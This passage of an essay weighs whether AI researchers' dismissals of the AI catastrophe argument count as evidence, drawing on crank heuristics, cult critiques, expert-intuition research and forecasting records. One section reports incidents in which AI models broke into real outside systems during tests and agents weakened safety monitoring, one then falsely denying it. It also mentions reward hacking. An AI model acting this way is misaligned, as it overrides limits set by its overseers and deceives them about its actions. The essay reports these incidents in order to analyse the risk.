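Thomas concedes that his analysis relies on a disputed view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances, since the outcome in these cases affects how many people exist. He still seems to have the better argument, because it would be strange if a Martian and an Earthling who shared all their geological evidence had to disagree about volcanoes.

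The anthropic shadow therefore isn't a good way to defend the catastrophe argument against the record of failed prophecies. Even if it worked, the defence would be only partial, because the argument also covers permanent loss of control, which could leave plenty of people alive to notice it. The more serious weakness of the record is that it consists of preachers' dates for the end of the world and volcanic eruptions, with few if any cases of people living alongside machines much more capable than they are.

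### A low place to start

The best defence of Ruth's rule is that it only sets a starting point, which specific evidence has to overcome. If she starts from the 200 failed prophecies, the odds are 201 to 1 against the catastrophe argument. She would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11 to reach 5%, the typical answer in Grace's survey, and 201 to reach 50%. It is reasonable to ask for evidence that strong from people who predict something unprecedented, and an argument that merely sounds plausible doesn't provide it.

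But Hinton and Bengio are worried about AI, and few failed prophets of doom had the most cited scientists in the relevant field on their side. If half of all sound warnings attracted such support, compared with 1 in 100 unsound ones, the likelihood ratio would be 50 and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 20%. A sceptic who thinks scientists are nearly as prone to such fears as everybody else might say that 1 in 6 unsound warnings attract it, which would make the ratio 3 and raise the chance only to 1.5%. Ruth can't choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 6 without finding out why the scientists are worried, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

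She could reasonably decide not to study the argument. But a rule that rejects every prediction of doom would reject the true ones too, so her "no" would be no better evidence than the housemate's "fine" when he hadn't opened the fridge. If all 80 of the experts who haven't studied the argument used this rule, their answers wouldn't be independent evidence, because they would all rest on the same list of failed prophecies.

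## Test the rules about absurdity, cults and cranks

Ruth may have ticked "no" without thinking about past prophecies. Perhaps the argument sounded to her like a crank's, or the people making it reminded her of a cult. Scientists have a lot of practice at spotting cranks, and a few have written down how they do it.

### Points for capital letters

*The Crackpot Index*, by the mathematical physicist John Baez, rates revolutionary theories of physics by adding up points for bad signs. A theory starts with −5 points. Its author then gets 5 for each word in capital letters, 10 for mentioning how long the work has taken, 40 for comparing themselves to Galileo and 50, the highest penalty, for making no concrete testable predictions. Many of these signs have nothing to do with physics. Capital letters don't make a theory false, but people who know enough physics to overturn it seldom write that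 way. *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, by Caldwell, adapts the idea for a mailing list about prime numbers and adds credits, taking 5 points off for each refereed publication in a closely related field.

In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists ways to decide within ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. One sign is that the authors don't use TeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians use. Others concern the mathematics, such as a conflict with a proven result. Aaronson once spent four months proving a limit on how fast any method could solve a certain problem, and afterwards he could reject papers that contradicted his result without reading them. Another sign is that the methods seem too weak for the problem, which he finds the hardest to apply but often decisive. He compares it to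 being blindfolded in Boston, driven around for twenty minutes and told you are in Beijing. Even if you can see pagoda roofs, you are probably in Chinatown, because a car couldn't have reached Beijing in that time.

Aaronson knows that if he is too strict, people will remember him as the reactionary who failed to recognise a new Ramanujan, and that if he is too lenient, he will spend his life proofreading crackpots' work. He says the TeX test catches at least 60% of wrong claims of a breakthrough. If 2% of correct claims also arrive without TeX, a wrong one is at least 30 times as likely to lack it as a correct one. The test would be worthless in a field where hardly anybody uses TeX.

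He could roughly estimate these rates because, as he says, the truth in mathematics comes out sooner or later. He already knew of two people who had made real breakthroughs without TeX, and a reader soon told him about a third. Nobody has a similar record for rules about whether a new technology will wipe out humanity.

### The clerk from Madras

In 1912 an engineering professor in Madras sent some results by a young accounts clerk, Srinivasa Ramanujan, to M. J. M. Hill at University College London. One of them was 1 + 2 + 3 + … = −1/12. Rao recounts in *Life and work of the Mathemagician Srinivasa Ramanujan* that Hill replied that Ramanujan had some ability but had "got on the wrong lines", and recommended Bromwich's textbook on infinite series.

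Hill was right that the sum grows without limit. But Ramanujan was giving values to series that have no ordinary sum, and he had theorems about when one could use them. By his methods 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has the value 1/4. Call the sum of all the whole numbers S. If you subtract the alternating series from it term by term, you are left with 4 + 8 + 12 + …, which is 4S. So

S − 1/4 = 4S, and therefore S = −1/12

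This subtraction isn't legitimate for ordinary sums, but a more rigorous method gives the same value, and string theorists now use it.

Two other English mathematicians returned Ramanujan's manuscripts without comment, according to the novelist C. P. Snow. Bollobás, in *The man who taught infinity*, says they took him for a crank. They are usually named as Baker and Hobson, which the Institute of Mathematical Sciences' *Baker & Hobson* traces to a book from 1980. If the names are right, both men changed their minds, because Baker and Hobson later signed Ramanujan's nomination to the Royal Society, as did Bromwich.

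Ramanujan would have scored some points on Baez's crackpot index. In January 1913 he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy that he was "striking out a new path" for himself. He had also complained to a friend that he would probably die in poverty like Galileo, but he left that out of the letter. Hardy glanced at the pages of strange theorems without proofs, decided that Ramanujan was a fraud and went off to give a lecture and play tennis. But all day he kept wondering whether a fraud clever enough to invent these theorems was more or less likely than an unknown mathematician of genius.

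That evening he went through them with his collaborator J. E. Littlewood. They already knew some of the results, could prove or disprove others, and could make no progress on many of the rest. By midnight they had decided that Ramanujan was a genius. The Institute of Mathematical Sciences quotes Hardy's later explanation that if the theorems were false, "no one would have had the imagination to invent them".

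We can't infer from Ramanujan's story how often scientists throw away good work, because nobody tells stories about the letters they ignored. He got through the screening because he kept writing to people and because an expert could check much of his letter in an evening. Supporters of the catastrophe argument have also kept writing to people, but an expert can't check much of their argument that quickly.

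### Eight rules the argument seems to break

In 2019 Krueger listed the rules by which the catastrophe argument fails at first glance. In plainer words, they are:

1. Only outsiders say it.
2. People who predict doom from new technology have a poor record.
3. Nobody can explain concretely how it would happen.
4. It comes from science fiction.
5. Nobody can test it.
6. It is too extreme.
7. The systems I train are as dumb as doorknobs.
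8. It is too far off.

Krueger thinks many of these rules are powerful and accurate, and says they can make people worried about AI catastrophe look like flat-earthers at first glance. He is therefore lenient with researchers who have seen only headlines.

A reader who described themselves as one of the more senior safety researchers disliked the list. They argued that the rule about outsiders was a caricature, since Krueger knew that some insiders were worried, and they wanted him to make the good heuristics "actually good". Another reader feared that the list would satisfy both camps, because the worried would find the rules silly and the sceptics could think of better versions.

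Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who knew the arguments well, took the rules more seriously. He found six of the eight compelling, all except those about outsiders and science fiction, and said they made him distinctly more sceptical. So rules of thumb can still be useful to someone who has done the reading. But Shah could weigh them against the argument, and someone who stops at the rules can't. Krueger's list also has nothing like Caldwell's credits, so a researcher who applies only these eight rules can't count any points in the argument's favour.

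### How often absurd things happen

Some people simply object that the idea of machines wiping out humanity is absurd. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Yudkowsky argues that absurdity is an extremely poor guide to the future. In 1913, for example, the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for telling investors that radio would soon carry voices across the Atlantic. Yudkowsky claims that people over the last few centuries would have done better to say "I don't know" than to call predictions absurd.

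Suppose 100 predictions sound absurd to you and you give each a 1 in 1,000 chance, while a friend who says "I don't know" gives each 50%. A common scoring rule gives each person a penalty of −ln(p) points, where p is the probability they gave to what actually happened. You lose 6.9 points for each absurd prediction that comes true and almost nothing for the others. Your friend loses 0.69 points on each prediction, or 69 in all. You do worse than your friend only if more than 10 of the 100 come true.

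It seems unlikely that so many would, if we include the absurd predictions everyone has forgotten. Yudkowsky is more convincing when he says that knowledge of how something works should override how it sounds. Most things fall when you let go of them, but if you can calculate that a helium balloon will rise, you should expect it to rise.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that every argument relies on a judgment of absurdity somewhere. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. Even if he had calculated that it would cost ten times its budget, he would still have been assuming that the Saudis couldn't build it for a tenth of what it would cost anyone else.

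One of Alexander's suggestions for knowing when to stop is to ask why you have heard of the claim. If the Saudi government plans to spend $500 billion on an absurd idea, you need to explain why. Ruth would likewise need to explain why Hinton, Bengio and more than a thousand employees of AI companies are worried about something absurd. She might say that frightening claims make a product sound powerful, but that motive fits a chief executive better than an academic. Alexander admits that this means speculating about people's motives, which he hates doing in an argument.

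### Robes and beads

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) is the text of a talk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb. It is still popular, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it again in June. Cegłowski had studied Bostrom's argument, so he is a doubter, but he also gives people who haven't studied it a reason not to.

He asks you to imagine visitors in robes and beads who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. You talk for an hour and can't fault their case. That is the inside view, in which you judge arguments on their merits. On the outside view, you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you conclude from all your experience that this is a cult.

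Cegłowski argues from both the inside and the outside view. In one of his inside arguments, he says that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee control. Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier, and emus defeated Australian soldiers with machine guns in the 1930s. The emus may be an exception, since people have wiped out many other species, often without meaning to. Cegłowski also doubts that a brilliant machine would have one simple goal. In the standard example, an AI turns everything into paper clips, but he thinks it would more likely write poems about them. These are objections to the argument itself, so someone who holds them has a view of it.

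The outside arguments judge the believers and the form of their belief. Some object to how the belief affects people, but a belief can make people behave badly and still be true. Cegłowski complains of rich men who think they are Batman, and of people who expect a superintelligence to take over the world and conclude that clever people should do so first. His complaint looks perceptive now that the heads of the leading AI companies have signed a statement about extinction and gone on building.

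He also calls the belief a religion, with an all-powerful and all-knowing AI, a world whose fate depends on acting now, and believers who need money. He counts four ways in which superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal. If people would find the idea attractive even if it were false, their belief is weaker evidence that it is true. But the prospect of immortality explains hope for a friendly AI better than it explains fear of extinction. Sceptics can have motives too, since a researcher who accepts the catastrophe argument may have to conclude that her life's work is dangerous.

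Cegłowski's best outside argument is that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers", a long chain of abstract reasoning that nobody can check by experiment. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is only 35%. This is a reason to doubt the conclusion itself, regardless of how eccentric its believers seem.

Cegłowski opens the talk with a story that makes the robes look less important. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, somebody asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Few claims could be more extreme, but the physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas nobody understands minds that well. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions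 about AI, including predictions that it will be safe.

The outside view may not have been Cegłowski's main concern. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, takes his chief worry to be that distant hazards distract people from the current misuse of AI.

### What a cult's habits say about its beliefs

Yudkowsky has an obvious stake in whether people who worry about AI are a cult, because many of them came to the subject through his writing. In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, he argues that any group with an unusual goal drifts towards cultishness unless it keeps resisting, much as a house warms up when you turn off the air conditioning. If good and bad causes drift equally, cultishness has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence about whether a cause is good. In *Cultish Countercultishness* (Read the Sequences),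 he adds that New Agers' frequent talk of quantum physics is no evidence against quantum physics. He also recognises that he can't settle the matter by arguing, since a real guru would have an elaborate argument for why his group wasn't a cult.

Cults have formed in the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* describes perhaps half a dozen groups there with very strange beliefs. One of them, the Zizians, has been linked to six violent deaths. Brennan, who is a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with such groups. Most insisted that the beliefs themselves did more damage than isolation or a domineering leader. These beliefs were mostly about psychology, demons and an obscure theory of decisions. But Brennan also thinks that expecting AI to end the world makes it hard for people to care about anything else,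 and that this can drive vulnerable people into bad groups.

This matters if Ruth was relying on these people's judgment. Suppose she gives the catastrophe argument a 2% chance of being right and then meets five people who accept it. If each has worked through it separately, and each one's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio is 32 and her estimate rises to about 40%. If four of them adopted the fifth's view, the combined ratio is 2 and her estimate rises to about 4%. Learning that they are a cult would then remove nearly all the support they had given the argument, but it wouldn't take her estimate below the 2% she started with.

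The UFO visitors are different because nobody else makes their claim. If a UFO were on its way, astronomers would probably have noticed, so the astronomers' silence counts against the visitors. People far outside the rationalist community now make the case about AI, so that community's cults can't discredit the argument in the same way.

The community also seems to tolerate criticism. *Is EA a cult?*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which overlaps with the rationalists, concedes that the movement has some cult-like features. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) published a list of gaps in the argument for catastrophe, which members of a cult don't usually do with their own doctrine.

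### The eight rules in late 2026

The claim that "only outsiders say it" was already false in 2015, when Alexander listed researchers who were worried. It is far less true now that Hinton, Bengio and staff at the leading companies have signed public warnings. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, even the UN Secretary-General has acknowledged that much of the research community is raising the alarm.

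The poor record of technological doomsayers still counts, but as the last section showed, it supplies only a low starting point.

The demand for a concrete explanation is now a weaker objection. In 2016 a curious researcher might have heard little beyond the paper clip thought experiment. She can now read Carlsmith's premises and say which one she thinks fails. The later steps, from some systems seeking power to humanity losing control altogether, are still sketchy, so Shah's reaction to this rule remains reasonable.

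The science-fiction rule is wrong about the history. A reader of Krueger's post *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* pointed out that in 1959 I. J. Good had raised the possibility of machines exterminating humanity. Even if Hollywood had thought of it first, that would matter only if people were citing the films as evidence.

The case for AI catastrophe can now be partly tested. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which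 agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation.

These incidents fit the argument's second premise, that it is difficult to give a system the intended goals. They are weaker evidence for the third, about seeking power, because a careless agent could switch off a monitor without trying to gain power. A sceptic who expected buggy software would not be very surprised by any of them, so they should make people only modestly more confident in the argument.

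Nobody can test the conclusion in advance. One of Krueger's readers compared this to the biblical claim that lamb's blood on your door tonight will save your child, where you have to decide whether to act before you can find out whether the claim is true. Anyone who followed the rule of believing only what experiments have confirmed would therefore reject every such warning, true or false.

The rule of dismissing a claim because "it is too extreme" applies just as it did in 2016. AI has improved, but human extinction is still just as extreme an outcome, and most extreme predictions turn out to be wrong.

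The rule about doorknobs was based on facts that have changed. The best AI systems now solve famous open problems in mathematics and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The models Ruth fits into hearing aids may still be as dumb as doorknobs, but they are now weak evidence of what the strongest systems can do.

Estimates of slow progress once supported the rule "It is too far off." *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* quotes an informal poll in which the economist Robin Hanson asked a few people with twenty years in the field how far AI had come in that time. They said about 5–10% of the way to human level, without noticeable acceleration. At that speed, the rest would take between 180 and 380 years. Hardly anyone could now defend the assumption of constant speed. Krueger's version of the rule also advised waiting until people could foresee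 more specific problems. That condition has been met, since agents that weaken their own monitoring are a specific problem.

### A dismissal from 2016

Suppose Ruth applied these rules in 2016, decided the argument was nonsense and hasn't thought about it since. Her decision was defensible then. She knew the systems of the day could do very little, and she was right not to expect a catastrophe from them.

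But Bostrom would have agreed with her about those systems. He was worried about much more capable ones that didn't exist yet. If both sides expected the AI of 2016 to be weak, its weakness has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it barely favors either side.

Two of the rules still give reason for doubt: doomsayers have a poor record, and the claim is extreme. Neither depends on Ruth's knowledge of AI, so anyone can apply them without asking her. A reader who has already allowed for both and then adds Ruth's "no" counts the same evidence twice.

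Some reasons for dismissing the argument stay relevant longer than others. If a researcher rejected it in 2016 because she thought, like Cegłowski, that complex minds have complex motives, her reason didn't depend on what AI could do that year, though she might want to check it against today's agents. If she reconsiders the question every year and still says no, her judgment dates from 2026. Surveys like Grace's, which ask researchers how much they have thought about the subject, could also ask when they last thought about it.

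## Decide whether a researcher's gut feeling is expert judgment

Ruth may instead have ticked "no" because of what she knows about AI. She heard the catastrophe argument in outline and felt within seconds that it "does not match how these systems behave". She can't say which premise fails, but she has trained hundreds of models, and the idea of a machine scheming for power seems absurd to her.

Doctors and mechanics also have hunches they can't explain, and those hunches are often worth trusting. Such a hunch counts as expert intuition if long practice with clear feedback has made it reliable. Ruth has had long practice, but it may not have been at judging this question.

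### Firefighters, nurses and stockbrokers

In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a joint paper on when to trust intuition. Klein had spent his career studying professionals with good hunches, while Kahneman had run experiments in which hunches went wrong. They had expected to disagree about intuition, but they report that they ended up agreeing about most of it.

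Klein's team had found that fire commanders hardly ever compared options. They usually thought of one plan, ran through it in their heads and went ahead if they saw no problem. In another study, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't say how they knew.

Kahneman had learned about intuition from his own failures. While serving in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training, and after each interview he felt sure he knew how the candidate would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about the next candidate.

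They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment is regular enough to give reliable signs of what is coming and they get plenty of practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and a commander who misses it soon learns of the mistake. A share price gives no such sign, because traders would already have acted on any public information that could predict it. An earlier review had found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under specifiable conditions.

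A task can have regular patterns even when its outcomes are uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, for example, but their bets pay off over time. In long-range political forecasting, by contrast, Philip Tetlock spent years testing highly educated specialists and found that they did no better than untrained people who read the newspapers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task rather than the specialists. The twentieth century would have gone very differently if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can work out how.

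The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a setting "kind" if its feedback is prompt and accurate, and "wicked" if the feedback teaches the wrong lesson. His example of a wicked setting is the hospital ward of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches kept coming true.

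The doctor presumably felt very sure of himself. Kahneman and Klein warn that a correct intuition feels the same as a mistaken one. We therefore need to look at what Ruth has had the chance to learn, however sure she feels.

### What Ruth gets to practise

"How these systems behave" could cover at least three judgments, and her experience prepares her for them unequally.

| Judgment | Are there reliable signs? | When does she find out? |
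|---|---|---|
| "This model will stop working if we halve its size." | Usually | Tomorrow |
| "AI won't be able to do that for 30 years." | Some, in past trends | In years or decades |
| "Machines far more capable than people won't take control." | Nobody knows | Never, or too late |

Training small speech models is close to a kind setting, because Ruth changes something, guesses what will happen and gets the answer by morning. The researchers in Grace's 2023 survey had worked in their area for a median of five years. Someone who ran three experiments a week for that long, allowing for holidays, would have checked about 700 guesses.

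These conditions only make skill possible, so it would still be worth checking that she has it. Before each run, she could write down which of two versions of a model she expects to do better. If she were right 35 times out of 50, she would almost certainly have some skill, since someone guessing by coin toss would do that well only about once in 300 sets of 50 tosses.

A researcher with five years' experience has not yet been able to check any of their own ten-year forecasts against what happened. And nobody has had practice predicting catastrophes caused by systems that don't exist yet.

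For those systems the setting may even be wicked. When a model misbehaves, engineers normally notice, adjust the training and try again, so they learn from experience that misbehaviour can be fixed. That is true of the systems they have worked on, but if a system could take control from people, they might not get a second try, and years of successful repairs would have made them overconfident.

People can also answer the wrong question without noticing. Kahneman and Klein describe asking people to guess the university grades of a student who could read fluently at the age of four. Most people replace this hard question with an easier one and immediately think of a grade as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only loosely related. Similarly, when Ruth is asked whether future AI could wipe out humanity, she may instead answer whether anything she has ever trained could do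 so, a question to which she has excellent grounds for saying no.

Researchers don't expect the familiar patterns to last. When Grace and colleagues asked about the AI systems of 2043, 69% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that at least some would often behave in ways that surprise people, and 82% expected some to find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. If they are right, a researcher's sense of how AI systems behave will be a less reliable guide to the systems of 2043 than it is to today's.

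### Twenty-seven years, or three

Researchers do have a track record on the pace of progress. In the 2023 survey, they estimated when AI would be able to solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI could do this within 27 years, or by about 2050.

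On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than as an ordinary paper. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct after volunteers had run it through several independent checking programs. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI had already released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes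 problem, in September.

A forecast of an even chance within 27 years still allows for success much sooner. If the researchers thought success equally likely in every year, their forecast implies a chance of about 7% within the first three. They probably expected the chance to grow as AI improved, which would make early success even less likely. Things with a 7% chance do happen, so one result like this is a bad miss but doesn't prove bad judgment.

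Experts on another panel did better. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts said 81% and another quarter said only 30%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the question's fuller wording, "solve or substantially assist in solving", which clearly covers what Claude did. The proof came more than 13 years before the deadline. This result favours the first group, who had given success 2.7 times the probability that the second group did, but even the second group thought success quite possible.

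Other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel.

| What they predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
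| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks, in hours of human work, that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the advances in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

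Todd explains some of his own mistakes by saying that on many tests, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Somebody who sees a score rise by two points in a year naturally expects about two more the next year, but if progress continues at the same rate, the score rises by four. Todd also didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

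His table of misses is weaker evidence against forecasters than it looks. Most of the predictions cover the same short period, and a single trend that lasted longer than expected would have made them all wrong, so they are not all separate errors. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

Still, researchers didn't learn quickly from what they saw. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for solving something like a Millennium problem was about 2054. If the two surveys are comparable, the median date moved about four years later despite another year of rapid progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do, in which case the typical researcher learned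 even more slowly.

Their dates also changed with the wording of the question, more than an experienced nurse's opinion of a baby would. In 2023, Grace's team asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked others for the chance that this would happen by certain years. The first group's answers put the 50% date 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. When the team asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was about 70 years later.

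Ruth's opinion on the speed of progress therefore deserves more weight than a bus driver's, and apparently more than a superforecaster's, but less than her opinion on tomorrow's training run.

### Being wrong about speed and wrong about danger

The fact that researchers badly misjudged the speed of AI isn't enough to conclude that they have probably misjudged its danger too. Only the first premise of the catastrophe argument concerns whether powerful systems will exist. The rest concern what goals those systems will have, what they will do and whether people can stop them.

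Suppose that in 2023 Ruth gave such systems a 20% chance of arriving in her lifetime, and a 2% chance of causing catastrophe if they did. Her overall figure was 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4%. After the news about the Riemann hypothesis, she raises the 20% to 90%, and the overall figure becomes 1.8%. That is more than four times as high, but it can't exceed 2% unless she also changes her mind about what the systems would do. A colleague who had also started at 20%, but put the danger at 30%, would go from 6% to 27%, so the same mistake about speed matters much more for the colleague.

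In the subtitle of an article, Williams asks whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Miners kept canaries because the gas that killed the bird would soon kill them too. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) mentions people who wonder if the proof is the beginning of superintelligence. Proving a theorem takes ability, so the proof is strong evidence for the first premise, but proving one doesn't require unintended goals or any interest in power.

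A bad forecast may be some higher-order evidence, since somebody who was wrong about one large question on the future of AI may be a poor judge of others. But nearly everybody made this mistake, so it can't help us tell who judges danger well.

The people who expected the fastest progress made the opposite mistake. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that, by their own measures, AI was moving at about 65% of the speed they had described. They raised that figure to about 75% in July. That is a good result for such a bold scenario, and much closer than an estimate of 2050 for something that happened in 2026. It is a reason to listen to them about speed, but neither they nor anyone else has had the chance to build a record of predicting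 what a superintelligence would do.

But the mistake about speed removes the basis for any dismissal that relied on powerful AI being too far off, and Ruth's gut feeling may have relied on that.

### An expert on which part?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has long argued that advanced AI may be uncontrollable, points out that AI researchers specialize in subfields. Being an expert on one part of AI doesn't make someone an expert on the dangers of the whole. Yampolskiy has an interest in this argument because it gives him a reason to discount many of the people who disagree with him, but psychological research supports it.

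Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is typical of professionals. Auditors may be good with hard figures, such as what customers owe, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than they predict hail. Kahneman was especially interested in people who take knowledge that works well in one task and apply it to another. A financial analyst may be a good judge of whether a company will sell its products but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

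Different researchers therefore have experience relevant to different premises. Someone who trains agents by rewarding them has seen many of them find ways to collect the reward without doing the job, so she has a sense of how hard it is to give a system the goals you intended. A researcher who builds systems that plan over weeks knows something about the first premise. Ruth, who shrinks speech models, has little experience with either. A historian or a security officer might be more useful than any of them for judging the later step, from some systems seeking power to humanity losing control. The gaps Field found in researchers' safety vocabulary are consistent with this specialization.

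Yampolskiy's point also applies to people who are worried. Hinton and Bengio are famous for their work on how neural networks learn, which gives them authority on what such networks may become able to do, but less on whether governments could shut one down.

It is encouraging when an expert sends you to someone else. According to Kahneman and Klein, people in trades with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error tend to know the limits of their skill. If Ruth says, "I do hearing aids, ask someone who works on agents," she is behaving more like a good expert than a colleague who instantly answers no.

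### The case for trusting the feeling anyway

It shouldn't count heavily against Ruth that she can't say what is wrong with the argument, because the nurses couldn't explain their judgments either. Researchers learned what the nurses were noticing by asking about particular babies, one incident at a time. The nurses were using signs of infection that were not yet in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults, so a textbook author would have been wrong to overrule them for lack of reasons.

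She may likewise have noticed things that people who write about AI in the abstract have missed. In his 2022 blog series *More Is Different for AI*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt distinguishes two ways of thinking about AI's risks, which he calls the engineering and philosophy approaches. People taking the engineering approach start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or are small but likely to grow. People taking the philosophy approach start from very advanced systems and use thought experiments, such as Bostrom's paper clip machine, to work out what those systems would be like. People who favour one approach often think the other is a waste of time.

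Ruth is an engineer in this sense. She has good reason to share Cegłowski's distrust of long arguments that nobody can check by experiment, because engineers find out when they are wrong about a model. Steinhardt himself thinks that findings from today's systems often apply surprisingly well to later ones.

But he also thinks, based on engineering experience, that most machine learning researchers underrate the philosophy approach. When models get much bigger, they sometimes gain abilities that smaller ones lacked altogether. Anyone who has watched this happen several times should expect future systems to differ from current ones in ways that experience with current ones won't reveal. Thought experiments are a poor tool for guessing what those differences will be, but they at least get people to consider the possibility. The forecasts about mathematics show what can go wrong when people rely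 too heavily on what current systems can do.

The best point in Ruth's favour is that worried specialists have no feedback on catastrophe either. Somebody who has spent ten years studying how AI might escape human control has never predicted a takeover and then found out whether it happened. Some specialists do experiments on today's models, which gives them practice on the second premise and perhaps the third. Beyond that, their dread is no more an expert intuition than Ruth's lack of worry. Kahneman and Klein say that people often become confident because their information fits together well, even when it is poor, and a detailed story about AI catastrophe can inspire confidence in this way.

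If neither feeling is skilled, it would be unfair to dismiss Ruth's and keep the specialist's. The specialist usually also has stated reasons, which other people can examine without trusting anybody's instincts. Ruth could give reasons too, if somebody questioned her as patiently as the researchers questioned the nurses. They might ask when a model last surprised her, what she had expected it to do, and what she would have to see in a model before she thought it was seeking power.

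Klein also invented the premortem, an exercise that would suit Ruth. Before a team carries out a plan, its members imagine that the plan has been a disaster and take two minutes to write down why. People think of more problems when they treat the failure as a fact. Ruth could imagine that it is 2050 and people have lost control of AI, and write down how it happened. The worried specialist could do the same for a 2050 in which very powerful AI is everywhere and nothing terrible has happened.

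## Work out what the experts' silence is evidence of

Most AI researchers have never published anything about the catastrophe argument. People new to the subject often infer that the argument is probably weak, because the experts would have taken it up by now if it were any good. This inference relies only on the silence of Ruth and her colleagues, not on what she thinks or how she answered a survey.

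The reasoning relies on a lack of uptake. Uptake means that the relevant experts notice an argument and then answer it, test it or build on it.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has studied when it is safe to reason from silence, including in a chapter titled *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, his 2022 newspaper column, gives an easy case. If you haven't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, it probably hasn't. Goldberg also describes telling a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen a great deal in two decades. The friend, who was well educated and followed the news, confidently denied it because he thought he would have heard, but the fall had attracted little coverage.

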